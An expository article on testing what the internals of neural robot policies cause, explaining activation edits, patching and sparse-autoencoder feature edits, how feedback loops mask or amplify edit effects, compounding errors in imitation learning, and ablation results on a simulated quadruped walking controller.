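# Testing what the internals of a robot policy cause: interventions judged by rollouts

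## What does it mean to intervene on a running robot policy?

A robot policy is a neural network that repeatedly turns observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into motor commands as the robot moves. Training sets the network's weights but does not label its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand and that represent cause and effect correctly.

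Researchers intervene on a policy to learn what its activations cause. An activation that rises whenever a walking robot tilts may drive the recovery or merely accompany the tilt. To find out which, an experimenter changes the activation while the policy runs and checks whether the robot behaves differently. This change is called an intervention, or an edit.

A robot's action moves its body, which changes what its cameras and joint sensors detect, and the policy computes its next action from the new readings. One run of the policy in this loop, in a simulator or on a real robot, is a rollout. Because the edit affects the later readings that the policy acts on, "the effect of the edit" can mean several different things.

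### The control cycle

At control step $t$ the robot and its surroundings are in some state $s_t$. The policy receives an observation $o_t$ of that state and, in some designs, a memory $m_t$ left over from earlier steps. Three equations describe one turn of the cycle:

$$h_t = f(o_t, m_t)$$
$$a_t = g(h_t)$$
$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$$

The first two equations describe the network, split at the point where the experimenter intends to edit it. $h_t$ is all the activations that cross the split, $f$ is the computation before it, and $g$ is the computation after it. The third equation describes the real or simulated physics. The new state produces a new observation, the network updates its memory if it has one, and the cycle repeats.

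An edit directly changes only $h_t$, not the weights or the world. In closed-loop operation, however, $s_{t+1}$ depends on $a_t$, so the edit may also change the observation, the memory and the unedited part of the computation from the next step onward. In open-loop use, the network makes predictions on recorded observations, and nobody executes those predictions, so they can't influence later observations.

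*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulated four-legged robot that gives a concrete example of the symbols. Every 20 milliseconds, the robot's controller receives 176 numbers: 36 for body motion, orientation, joint positions, joint speeds and commanded velocities, and 140 depth measurements of the ground underneath. These pass through two ordinary layers and then an LSTM, a type of network layer with a memory, here 256 numbers that persist from one controller step to the next. The controller then outputs 12 motor torques, three per leg, and the simulator advances the physics by four steps of 5 milliseconds before the controller receives its next input.

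For a robot arm, the state also includes whatever the arm is handling. *WorldToken* (2026), a study of learning from demonstrations, points out that a small error in one action can change later images, object positions and contacts.

### Walking controllers and vision-language-action models

Most of the intervention experiments use one of two kinds of policy. The older and smaller kind is the walking controller, which is trained by reinforcement learning. A simulated robot tries out movements, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-reward movements more likely. Rush and colleagues rewarded the robot for keeping close to commanded speeds and penalized it for faults such as knee collisions and abrupt changes in torque.

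Their controller outputs torques directly. Many others output target joint angles instead, among them the one in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then converts each target into a torque $u$ by a fixed formula,

$$u = K_p(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q},$$

where $q$ is the joint's present angle, $\dot{q}$ its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are constants. The policy typically renews its targets 30 to 100 times a second while the PD controller runs at 500 to 2,000, according to *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (2023). An edit to such a policy therefore shifts a target and not a force. How much force results depends on where the joint happens to be, and a second, faster feedback loop is at work before the policy has computed anything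 new. (The 2021 controller also takes its own previous actions as an input, so an edit can come back to it even if the body has barely moved.)

The larger kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It is a vision-language model, a network first trained on images and text, that is then trained on robot data to turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, divides VLAs into two families. Some produce actions as discrete tokens, the units that language models take in and produce, and others produce real numbers directly.

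*OpenVLA* (2024) presents a model from the token family. It divides each action dimension into 256 equal bins and assigns them to the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The model then predicts bins the same way it would predict the next word. A slight change in its activations either leaves the chosen bin unchanged or switches it to another.

The best-known model of the continuous family is *π0*, from the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). It joins a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters to an action expert, a separate set of about 300 million weights that handles the robot's joint state and actions. The two interact only through shared attention layers, where one position in a sequence draws on information at others. The model predicts an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future actions generated together.

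The action expert generates the chunk by flow matching. In training, it receives a blend $(1-\tau)x_0 + \tau x_1$ of random noise $x_0$ and a demonstrated chunk $x_1$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, $x_1 - x_0$. To act, it starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the directions it predicts until the noise has become a chunk of actions.

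π0 takes ten such steps per chunk, which means ten passes through the action expert. An experimenter who edits the action expert has to say whether the edit applies to all ten passes or to some. The starting noise matters too. Two predictions from an identical observation will differ if their noise differs, edit or no edit, so a clean comparison reuses the same noise.

Chunks also change the timing of the control cycle. Black and colleagues' robots execute 16 actions (0.8 seconds) or 25 actions (half a second), depending on the robot, before the model predicts again. Until then, they follow the chunk open-loop, without using new images. Later systems also execute actions in chunks. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a successor whose 860-million-parameter action expert outputs chunks at 50 actions a second. In *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), a policy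 derived from the intermediate model π0.5 executes 25 of every 50 predicted actions. For these policies, $a_t$ is best read as the executed part of a chunk, and one cycle lasts as long as that part takes.

### Ablation, patching and feature edits

Ablation removes a component's signal by overwriting it with an uninformative value, usually zero or the component's average. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide written for language-model research, describes the average as slightly better founded, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

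Using the average causes its own problem in a walking robot. Rush and colleagues ablate a neuron by holding it at its mean over the gait cycle. But during steady walking, the memory activations trace a closed curve once per stride, and their mean lies in the middle of that curve, where the unedited controller never goes. An off-distribution activation is an internal state that an edit creates and the unedited policy would not produce. If the robot stumbles after such an edit, the cause may be either the loss of the information the neuron carried or the policy's response to a state it would not normally reach.

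Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter records activations in one run, the donor, and writes them over the corresponding activations in another run, the recipient.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain how to read the result in a language model. Take "The Louvre is in" as the donor and "The Colosseum is in" as the recipient. Run the first prompt and save the output of one layer; run the second with that saved output in place of its own; then compare the scores that the model assigns to "Paris" and "Rome" as the next word. If the difference between the two scores moves towards Paris, the patched layer carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. It need not carry the fact that the sentence is English or that it asks for a location, because both prompts share those properties. Then repeat for the next layer. Each patch costs one forward pass, a single computation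 from input to output, and one predicted word is enough to judge it, because that word is the behaviour in question. (A language model that writes a long answer does feed its own words back to itself, but this test stops at the first one.)

Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying them from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the original activations are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting only one leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that this component is not involved.

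Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, extended patching from a single forward pass to a whole rollout. They record a VLA's activations while it completes task A, then start task B and, at every step $t$, overwrite the activations of chosen layers with those from step $t$ of the earlier run:

$$h_t^{B} \leftarrow h_t^{A}$$

The rest of the network computes as usual, and the robot executes the resulting action. If task B lasts longer than the recording, patching stops when the recording ends and the policy continues unedited. The two runs are matched only by timestep, so at step 80 the donor's arm may have been closing on a cup while the recipient's arm is still moving toward a bowl.

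A third family of edits targets units that are smaller than layers and more meaningful than neurons. Single neurons are often poor targets because many respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing features as overlapping combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to separate these features. It converts an activation vector $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from the list.

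Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, edit a feature by multiplying its strength by a factor $\alpha$, where 0 removes it, 1 leaves it alone and anything above 1 amplifies it. With $z'$ for the altered list, the policy continues from

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z),$$

where $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the SAE's reconstruction. Only the difference between two reconstructions enters the policy, so whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place. This precaution is worth having. When Jin and colleagues instead replaced the activations of OpenVLA's layer 16 outright with a reconstruction that accounted for 99.9% of their variance, the success rate in simulated manipulation tasks fell from 68% to zero, although π0.5 kept at least 95% under the same treatment at every layer they tried.

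### Three meanings of "the effect"

Write $E$ for the edit, so that the edited policy computes its action as $g(E(h_t))$. The one-step effect is the change in the action when observation and memory stay fixed:

$$\delta_t = g(E(h_t)) - g(h_t).$$

The recorded-path effect extends this over time. The experimenter runs the unedited policy, saves every observation and memory state, and computes $\delta_0, \delta_1, \delta_2$ and so on along that recording, so the robot never executes an edited action.

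For the rollout effect the edited policy acts and the world responds. Choose a measure $Y$ of behaviour, such as sideways drift, falls or task success, and compare:

$$\Delta = Y(\text{edited rollout}) - Y(\text{unedited rollout}),$$

usually as an average over many pairs of rollouts.

Suppose an edit makes a walking robot lean slightly to the left (the numbers here are invented). At one instant in mid-stride, the edit adds half a newton-metre of torque at the right hip, enough to tip the body a little leftward. This is a one-step effect. Now suppose the comparison is made over a recording of ten seconds of straight walking, and it gives roughly the same leftward push at each of the 500 steps of 20 milliseconds. This is the recorded-path effect. Anyone who adds up the 500 pushes will expect the robot to veer far to the left or fall over.

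When the edited policy controls the robot, the body actually leans a little after the first step, the sensors register the lean, and the policy computes its second action from those readings. The robot might settle into a barely visible lean and finish five centimetres left of its line. It might tip further with each stride and fall. It might also correct too strongly and finish to the right of the line, so that the one-step effect and the rollout effect have opposite signs. All of these outcomes are compatible with the same 500 recorded numbers, because the recording comes from an upright robot and holds no information about what the policy does once the body leans. The one-step and rollout effects must agree only at the first step, where the two rollouts still share the same observation and memory, so their actions differ by exactly $\delta_0$.

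Published experiments differ in what they measure. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched π0.5 and NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 steps drawn at random from recorded demonstrations, without executing any actions. At each step they measured the change in flow-matching error against the demonstration, rather than the change in the action itself, and then averaged over all the steps. They propose closed-loop rollouts as future work. Grant and colleagues treat rollouts as the ground truth for any claim about mechanism.

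One of Rush and colleagues' ablations shows how far apart the quantities can be. They fixed the controller's reading of the robot's sideways velocity at zero during forward walking, and the robot slipped sideways more than before. Yet whenever the true sideways velocity is zero, the edit leaves the reading unchanged and so has no one-step effect.

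## How can feedback cancel an edit or enlarge it?

The quadruped with the fixed velocity reading slipped because its controller could no longer correct a drift that it had no way to detect. A loop with a single number in it is enough to work out what such corrections do to an edit. Let $x_t$ be a robot's distance from the line it should follow, and let each action shift the robot directly:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -k x_t + d.$$

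In the unedited policy $k = 0.5$ and $d = 0$, so each action removes half of the remaining distance. (The numbers are invented, and no trained policy is this simple.)

### A constant push

Now let an edit add $d = 0.1$ to every action, and start the robot on its line. The first action is 0.1, which is the one-step effect in full. The robot is then 0.1 off the line, so the second action is $-0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.05$, and the third is 0.025. Putting the two equations together gives

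$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + d,$$

and the robot comes to rest where $x_{t+1} = x_t$, at $x^* = d/k = 0.2$.

At that point the action is $-0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0$, which is also what the unedited policy does when the robot is on its line. After ten steps the action is below 0.0001. The edit still adds 0.1 at every step, but the policy's correction subtracts 0.1, so anyone who read only the action log from there on would wrongly conclude that the edit had worn off. A steady wind of the same strength would also move the resting point to 0.2, but the logged action there would be −0.1, because the wind acts outside the policy and the policy's action has to cancel it.

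Without the correction ($k = 0$), the robot moves 0.1 at every step and ends up 10 units off after 100 steps. Adding up the recorded-path effect over those steps also gives 10, because the recording comes from a robot on its line, where the edit changes the action by 0.1 every time. With the correction, the rollout effect, measured as final distance, is one-fiftieth of that.

Feedback only shrinks the effect of slow pushes. Suppose the edit alternates, +0.1 at one step and −0.1 at the next, as an edit tied to the rhythm of a gait might. The robot ends up swinging between −0.067 and 0.067, a range of 0.133, compared with 0.1 without correction. By the time the policy reacts, the push has changed sign, so the same $k$ that shrinks the effect of a constant edit makes this swing a third larger.

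A policy with memory can cancel even more of an edit's effect. If it keeps a running total $m_t$ of past distances and also subtracts $0.1\,m_t$ from each action, the total keeps changing until $x$ is exactly zero. The robot then returns fully to its line, the action returns to zero, and the only remaining trace of the edit is $m = 1$ in the memory. A recurrent walking controller could in principle learn something like this.

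With many variables the algebra is the same, in matrices. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, studied neural networks deployed inside control loops and derived how far a small error in a network's parameters shifts the state. Written for an edit, the result is

$$\Delta x \approx (I - \Phi)^{-1} b,$$

where $\Phi$ describes how a deviation at one step carries over to the next and $b$ is what the edit contributes at each step. In the scalar loop $\Phi = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, which gives 0.2 again. The formula holds only if every eigenvalue of $\Phi$ lies inside the unit circle, so that deviations die out when nothing renews them, and only for small deviations around a steady state. (An edit at one single step leaves a different trace in this loop, which a later section works out.)

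### Edits that change the correction itself

Many edits do something other than add a constant. Ablating a neuron that carries the measured distance, for instance, would weaken $k$.

An edit that halves $k$ to 0.25 does not change the action while the robot is on the line, because $x = 0$ there and the action is zero for any $k$. The one-step effect is therefore zero on the line, the recorded-path effect is zero along the whole recording, and an undisturbed rollout looks normal. If a push moves the robot to $x = 1$, the unedited policy leaves $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$ of that displacement after five steps, and the edited policy leaves $0.75^5 \approx 0.24$.

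Lippi describes a related difficulty, the "Identifiability Trap", in controllers that keep learning while they run. Holding the system still removes the movement from which the network could learn how the system responds. An experimenter who tests edits on a well-balanced robot has the same problem. In a simulator, the experimenter can easily fix this by pushing the robot or starting it off its line. Steady noise also helps. If random shoves of a fixed typical size hit the robot at every step, halving $k$ widens the spread of its distance from the line by about 31%, since the variance is proportional to $1/(1-(1-k)^2)$.

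Next, suppose an edit changes $k$ to −0.1. The policy now pushes slightly away from the line, and $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t$. A robot exactly on the line stays there, but one that starts with an error of 0.01 is about 1.2 away after 50 steps, because $1.1^{50} \approx 117$. In the recording, the unedited policy halves the error at every step, so the edit's effect on the action also halves, and the recorded-path effects add up to just 0.012. That sum is a hundred times too small, whereas for the constant push it was fifty times too large. The sum alone doesn't reveal the growth, though an experimenter who knew the physics and noticed that the effect is proportional to $x$ could predict it. That is much harder with 176 inputs and unknown physics.

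Making the correction stronger isn't safe either. A deviation shrinks only while $|1-k| < 1$, that is, for $k$ between 0 and 2. At $k = 2.2$ each action overshoots by more than the error it should remove, and the robot swings from side to side in growing arcs. So an experimenter who turns up a feature that carries an error signal can destabilize the loop just as surely as one who reverses it. (The next section comes to a simulated quadruped that ran ever faster after one ablation.)

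### Causes that leave no correlation

Suppose an experimenter repeats the constant edit in many rollouts, with a different $d$ between −0.1 and 0.1 each time, and correlates $d$ with the last logged action. The correlation is zero, although $d$ appears directly in the formula for that action.

Much of causal inference rests on the faithfulness assumption, which rules such cases out by assuming that two variables are uncorrelated only where the structure of the causal graph forces them to be. The usual defence is that a cause could go unnoticed only if several influences cancelled exactly, and that exact cancellation is a coincidence with probability zero.

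In a feedback loop, the controller produces this cancellation by design. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, demonstrated this with very simple simulated controllers. In one, the controlled quantity is the sum of the controller's output and an outside disturbance, and the output keeps changing as long as the controlled quantity is off its target. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the controlled quantity had a correlation of 0.043 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the output, although both directly cause it. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these runs as indistinguishable from zero. The disturbance and output correlated at −0.999, even though the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled quantity, which correlates with neither. Collecting more data or slightly changing the controller's settings does not make the missing correlations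 appear.

Another of the examples is nearly the scalar loop. The output is proportional to the error, and the environment adds up outputs over time. A constant disturbance $D$ on the output leaves an error of size $D/k$, which a strong controller makes too small to measure, while the output settles at $-D$. (That is the wind from above. When the push comes from inside the policy, even the output goes quiet.)

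Faithfulness is an assumption about passive observation. Editing a policy is an intervention, which is better, but Kennaway points out that control systems create problems for interventions too. Forcing a controlled quantity to a chosen value means overpowering the controller, which drives it into a state it would not normally reach. A weaker intervention is another disturbance for the controller to cancel. The visible effect may also appear in the wrong place. For example, a candle next to a thermostat leaves the thermostat at its usual temperature and cools the rest of the room.

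The same reasoning gives a test for the presence of a control loop, which Kennaway takes from the psychologist William Powers. The experimenter disturbs a variable through a route that should physically change it. If the variable barely moves, the experimenter looks for a second variable that changes in the direction opposite to the disturbance. Finding one is evidence of a control loop, and the second variable is probably the loop's output. As the alternating edit shows, the disturbance must be small and slow enough for the controller to handle.

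A null rollout effect in a robot policy is therefore ambiguous. The edited component may do nothing, or the rest of the loop may undo a large effect. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter needs to log at least the memory and the one-step effect along the edited rollout, in addition to the outcome. Kennaway's demonstrations are theoretical and use idealized controllers, so they show that complete masking is possible and robust, but not how often it occurs in trained networks.

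### How errors compound in learned policies

Researchers have studied the opposite case, in which feedback makes an error grow, in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. The error there comes from imperfect copying rather than from an experimenter, but it enters the same feedback loop.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives the classic bound on how a policy's mistakes accumulate, which grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as measured on the demonstrator's states. A mistake can take it to states that the demonstrations don't cover, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong as well. A mistake at the first of $T$ steps then results in $T$ bad steps, one at the second results in $T-1$, and the expected total is about $\varepsilon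 T^2/2$. With $T = 100$ and one mistake per thousand steps, the policy would average 0.1 bad steps per run if mistakes didn't affect later steps, and about 5 in the worst case.

This calculation counts actions as right or wrong, which makes sense for chess moves. A torque is practically never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can approximate a smooth function as closely as one likes and still have an error rate of 100% on this count, so the quadratic bound no longer limits anything. (Dividing actions into bins, as OpenVLA does, restores the count, but they argue that the rounding error can compound in turn.)

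They put stability in its place. A system is stable in their sense if the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially. Compare two runs with starting states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and with extra inputs $v_j$ and $v'_j$ added to the policy's actions. There must be constants $C \ge 1$ and $0 < \rho < 1$ such that

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{j=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-j}\,\|v_j-v'_j\|.$$

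The scalar loop with $k = 0.5$ satisfies this with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and a constant extra input of 0.1 gives the limit of 0.2.

One of their lemmas translates directly into a statement about edits. Read "unedited policy" for their expert and "edited policy" for their imitator. The imitator's error on the expert's states, summed over a run, is then the total size of the recorded-path effect, and the error on execution is the rollout effect. If the loop with the edited policy is stable, and the edited policy changes its action by at most $L$ per unit of change in the state, then

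$$\text{rollout effect} \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)\times \text{summed recorded-path effect}.$$

The rollout effect here has to be a cost that varies smoothly with states and actions, such as the distance from the line, summed over all steps. For the constant push, the multiplier is 5, so a recorded-path effect of 10 guarantees a cost of at most 50. The true value is about 20. This guarantee would justify single-step testing, except that its condition concerns the edited loop, which a recording of the unedited robot doesn't test. The edit with $k = -0.1$ violates the condition, so the lemma gives no bound for it.

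Could one assume that a small edit to a stable system leaves it stable? The main result of Simchowitz and colleagues is a warning against that. They construct two systems with two state variables, $x$ and $y$. With their free parameter set to 0.4, the systems are

$$\text{A:}\quad x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u_x, \quad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + u_y$$
$$\text{B:}\quad x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + u_x, \quad y' = 0.2y + u_y$$

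Both systems are stable without control. In A, the expert applies $u_x = -1.4x - 0.6y$ and $u_y = 0.6x$; in B, it applies $u_x = 0.9x - 0.6y$ and $u_y = 0$. In its own system, each expert brings $x$ to zero in a single step and shrinks $y$ by a factor of five. Demonstrations in which $x$ is always zero look identical in A and B, because the experts differ only in how they respond to $x$. But if B's expert controls system A, $x' = 2.3x$, so any error in $x$ more than doubles at every step. Errors grow just as fast when A's expert controls B. A learner that can't tell which system it is controlling might compromise between the experts, but even the best compromise lets errors grow by 15% a step in one of the two systems.

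From this they prove that in some imitation problems with stable physics and stable experts, the error of any smooth policy with at most state-independent noise grows at least like $1.05^H$ over $H$ steps, up to a ceiling. That is a factor of 11 after 50 steps and 131 after 100. If the physics is unstable without control and the state has enough dimensions, they prove that the error in some problems grows like $2^H$, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. The bases 1.05 and 2 come from the problems constructed for the proofs, not from measurements of any robot.

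They also trained policies on the stable construction. As ordinary imitation training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error in rollouts rose, which is a problem for anyone who relies on single predictions. Random actions did better in the long run than every learned policy, because the physics was stable and the learned policies destabilized it. Diffusion policies, which turn noise into actions in steps much as flow matching does, did better than plain regression, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions helped further.

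The exponential theorems concern learners that have only demonstrations to learn from, so they don't cover every robot policy. Walking controllers trained by reinforcement learning practise in their own loop, where an unstable controller would have earned little reward. Policies that act in chunks or use memory also fall outside the class covered by the $1.05^H$ theorem. Even for plain imitation, the error grows only polynomially if the expert stabilizes the loop and the demonstrations spread out in all directions, for instance because someone added noise while recording them. The mechanism still carries over to edited policies, because training selected the policy before it was edited. An edit that alters only the response to $x$ has no recorded-path effect in a recording where $x$ stays at zero, but it may still turn A's expert into something like B's.

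### Why contact makes effects jump

All these bounds assume that a slightly different action has a slightly different result. Even where that is true, the size of an edit can decide between compensation and runaway. Lippi tests controllers on a simulated joint that stiffens as it bends:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + 0.15\,x_t^3 + u_t,$$

plus noise, with a hard stop at 5 radians. Leave out the noise and give this joint the scalar loop's policy with $k = 0.5$. A constant edit of 0.25 then moves the resting point to about 0.65, where it stays. An edit of 0.35 has no resting point nearby. The joint creeps past 1 within eight steps, speeds up, and reaches the stop at step 19. The limit lies at 0.3, and the one-step effects on either side of it look much alike.

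Contact removes the smoothness. A fingertip just above a block exerts no force on it, but a millimetre lower it may knock the block over. Suppose a gripper in the scalar loop grasps a handle only if it is within 0.25 of the right position. An edit of $d = 0.1$ leaves it 0.2 off and every grasp succeeds, while $d = 0.13$ leaves it 0.26 off and every grasp fails. Measured by success rate, the first edit has no effect and the second has the largest effect possible.

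Contact can also cancel the effect of an edit. A peg that is already in its hole can't move sideways, however the edit changes the policy's internal state, but the same edit a second earlier would have made the peg miss. So the effect of an edit on a manipulation task depends heavily on its timing.

### Measured rates of error growth

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how fast errors grow at individual states in manipulation. Policies that predict chunks of actions are a natural subject because they receive feedback only between chunks, so the effect of an edit can accumulate uncorrected within each one. If the policy in the scalar loop planned 25 actions at a time and each included the extra 0.1, the robot would be off by 2.5 at the end of every chunk instead of 0.2.

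Starting from a state in simulation, Goyal adds a small random error to the translation part of one action, about as large as the policy's typical prediction error, and compares the run with an undisturbed one. In the open-loop version, both runs replay the same remaining actions. In the closed-loop version, the policy makes a new prediction at every step in both runs, using the same random draws. Goyal fits a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the runs. The line's slope $\lambda$ is the distance's growth rate per step. The scalar loop has $\lambda = \ln 0.5 = -0.69$ with its normal correction, 0 with no correction, and $\ln 1.1 = 0.095$ with $k = -0.1$.

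A state counts as unstable if the fitted distance at least doubles over the measurement window, as stable if it at least halves, and as neither if the change is smaller or too uncertain. The experiments cover twelve tasks from three simulated benchmark families, using diffusion policies for single tasks and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 for the kitchen tasks. Goyal reports these values, among others, for the open loop along recorded demonstrations; the growth column is calculated from the median rate.

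| Task | Median $\lambda$, 24 steps | Growth over 24 steps | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.007 | 1.2× | 5.5% | 18.4% | 42.0% |
| Can | 0.009 | 1.2× | 2.9% | 15.1% | 60.6% |
| Lift | 0.015 | 1.4× | 0.0% | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Open cabinet | 0.016 | 1.5× | 1.2% | 3.2% | 74.4% |
| Square | 0.017 | 1.5× | 1.5% | 27.9% | 62.4% |
| Tool hang | 0.026 | 1.9× | 1.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |

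The typical growth rate is close to zero, so most errors neither grow nor shrink much within 24 steps. But the rates vary widely, and in the lift task the 95th percentile is 0.184 per step, a fitted growth of more than eightyfold over the 24 steps. Tool hang, which requires a precise insertion, has the highest median rate in the family of tasks that also includes lift, can and square. That fits the idea that contact raises growth rates, though Goyal cautions that the medians don't establish difficulty as the cause.

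The last column shows how much the result depends on the window. The same runs look mostly neutral over 24 steps but mostly unstable over 8, because the gap between the two runs being compared grows quickly at first and then levels off. Part of that early growth may be the arm carrying out the disturbed command. A growth rate means little unless its window is reported, and an 8-step rate is not a sound basis for extrapolating to a whole task.

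Goyal's closed-loop results are more surprising, though they are reported mainly as labels. With new predictions at every step, only 3 to 88 states per task were labeled stable, while hundreds were not. Very few states were unstable in the open loop but stable in the closed loop, which is the change feedback produces in the scalar loop. Predicting again at every step often stopped an error from growing but rarely shrank it.

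These policies may still correct errors. The method measures whether the disturbed run returns to the undisturbed one, but a robot can pick up a can just as well along a slightly different path. Slow correction also falls into the neutral class. With $k = 0.02$, for example, a deviation would still be at 62% of its original size after 24 steps. Neutral states are still a risk when editing activations, because most edits inject a new error at every step, whereas Goyal injects only one. If each error persists, they add up as they do in the loop with $k = 0$.

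### Does compounding explain why closed-loop policies fail?

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found that compounding errors don't fully explain why imitation policies without action chunking often fail. Many researchers had attributed these failures to the policy acting on a fresh observation at every step, which gives it the most chances to make new errors that then compound through the feedback loop.

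One simulated benchmark uses demonstrations from scripts that imitate human habits by following narrow, smooth paths and sticking to a plan over time. The scripts can generate fresh data throughout training, so a shortage of demonstrations can't explain a failure. On two tasks, policies that predicted one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that predicted and executed actions in chunks of 25 did well.

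On one of the tasks, Park and Levine then trained a policy that outputs one action per step, based on an observation from up to nine steps earlier, with the delay drawn at random. This policy samples actions as often as the one that failed, so it should also have failed if frequent sampling were the whole problem. It performed strongly, though not as well as the policy with chunks. They cite an earlier finding by Lazzati and colleagues that delayed policies can match chunked ones on human demonstrations.

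Their alternative explanation is that the demonstrations follow plans the policy cannot see. A human who is halfway round an obstacle on the left keeps going left because of an earlier decision. A policy that receives only the current state must guess the plan again at every step, and it may switch between plans that each would have worked. To test this, they had the script that generated the data draw a new plan at every step, so there was no persistent plan to miss. The gap between single actions and chunks shrank but did not close. They conclude that compounding and missing plans may both contribute.

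The delay test is harder to interpret than it looks, because a policy that acts on old observations is also slower to react to its own recent errors. Goyal, summarizing the same work by Lazzati and colleagues, lists this as one way delay reduces the effect of accumulated errors. If so, the delayed policy's success is partly evidence for compounding. The experiment with redrawn plans doesn't have this weakness, and its result is consistent with both causes. Both experiments use scripted demonstrations, and most of the results average only two training runs.

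Two other results from the benchmark matter for single-step testing, whichever explanation is correct. Policies that received a history of past states predicted the demonstrated actions more accurately but could do worse in rollouts. Policies that received the same information with differently scaled inputs had almost the same prediction error on recorded data but differed substantially in task performance. On one task, Park and Levine also measured each policy's error on the states it reached by itself, using a fresh plan from the script as the reference. This error tracked performance better than the error on recorded data did.

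The dispute means that when an edit has a large effect on a rollout, there are at least two possible causes. The edit may have destabilized the feedback loop, so that a small deviation grew step by step, or it may have switched the policy from one workable plan to another at a single moment. Logging the distance between edited and unedited rollouts at every step should help distinguish the two. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, while a switch of plan would more likely appear as a sudden bend where the paths diverge.

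## What have ablations of walking controllers shown?

Walking controllers are easy to study with ablations because a fall is easy to score and a simulator can run hundreds of robots at once. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage part of a brain to find out what that part does. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) applied it to several neural networks, including a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Rush and colleagues ran what are probably the most detailed experiments on a legged robot, using the quadruped from several earlier examples. They combined ablations with physical pushes, and much of what they found would not have appeared without the pushes.

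### Ablating a signal while pushing the robot

Rush and colleagues trained four versions of their controller, two on flat ground and two on mixed terrain with slopes and stairs. For one version of each pair, random forces acted on the body during training. In the tests, the robot walks forward at a commanded 2 m/s until a sideways force of 3.5 times its weight hits it for 80 milliseconds, or four controller steps. That force would add about 2.7 m/s of sideways speed to a body in free flight. The tests measure the recovery rate, which is the share of simulated robots that regain their balance and walk on.

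Averaged over the gait cycle, the version trained with both terrain and forces recovered in 54.1% of trials, compared with 3.6% for the version trained with terrain alone and none for the other two. The training forces had never exceeded 0.24 times body weight in any direction. Recovery depended heavily on timing, with the robot recovering in 98% of trials if the push came just as the left front and right hind feet landed, but in only 5% if it came 200 milliseconds later.

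The ablation experiments use this most robust version and the favourable moment, and they treat the recovery rate without an ablation as 100%. They can therefore detect edits that reduce recovery, but not edits that improve it.

The robot recovers by swinging its right hind leg outward to a hip angle of about 150 degrees and landing on a wider base. The version trained on terrain alone swings the same leg outward but stops at about 100 degrees and falls.

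### Signals that matter only under a push

The simplest ablations fix one sensor signal or command at zero or at its average before it enters the network. Rush and colleagues did this in undisturbed walking and again with the push. Their results, sorted by recovery rate:

| Signal held constant | Effect on undisturbed walking | Recovery after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways velocity | more sideslip | 0.00 |
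| Joint angles | none listed | 0.00 |
| Roll rate | none visible | 0.12 |
| Roll angle | none visible | 0.55 |
| Depth readings of the ground | none listed | 0.60 |
| Commanded forward speed | robot stops | 0.68 |
| Vertical velocity | none visible | 0.75 |
| Forward velocity | robot speeds up | 0.78 |
| Joint speeds | none listed | 0.79 |
| Pitch angle | none visible | 0.98 |
| Pitch rate | none visible | 0.99 |
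| Vertical component of gravity | more yawing | 1.00 |
| Yaw rate | none listed | 1.00 |
| Commanded sideways speed | none listed | 1.00 |
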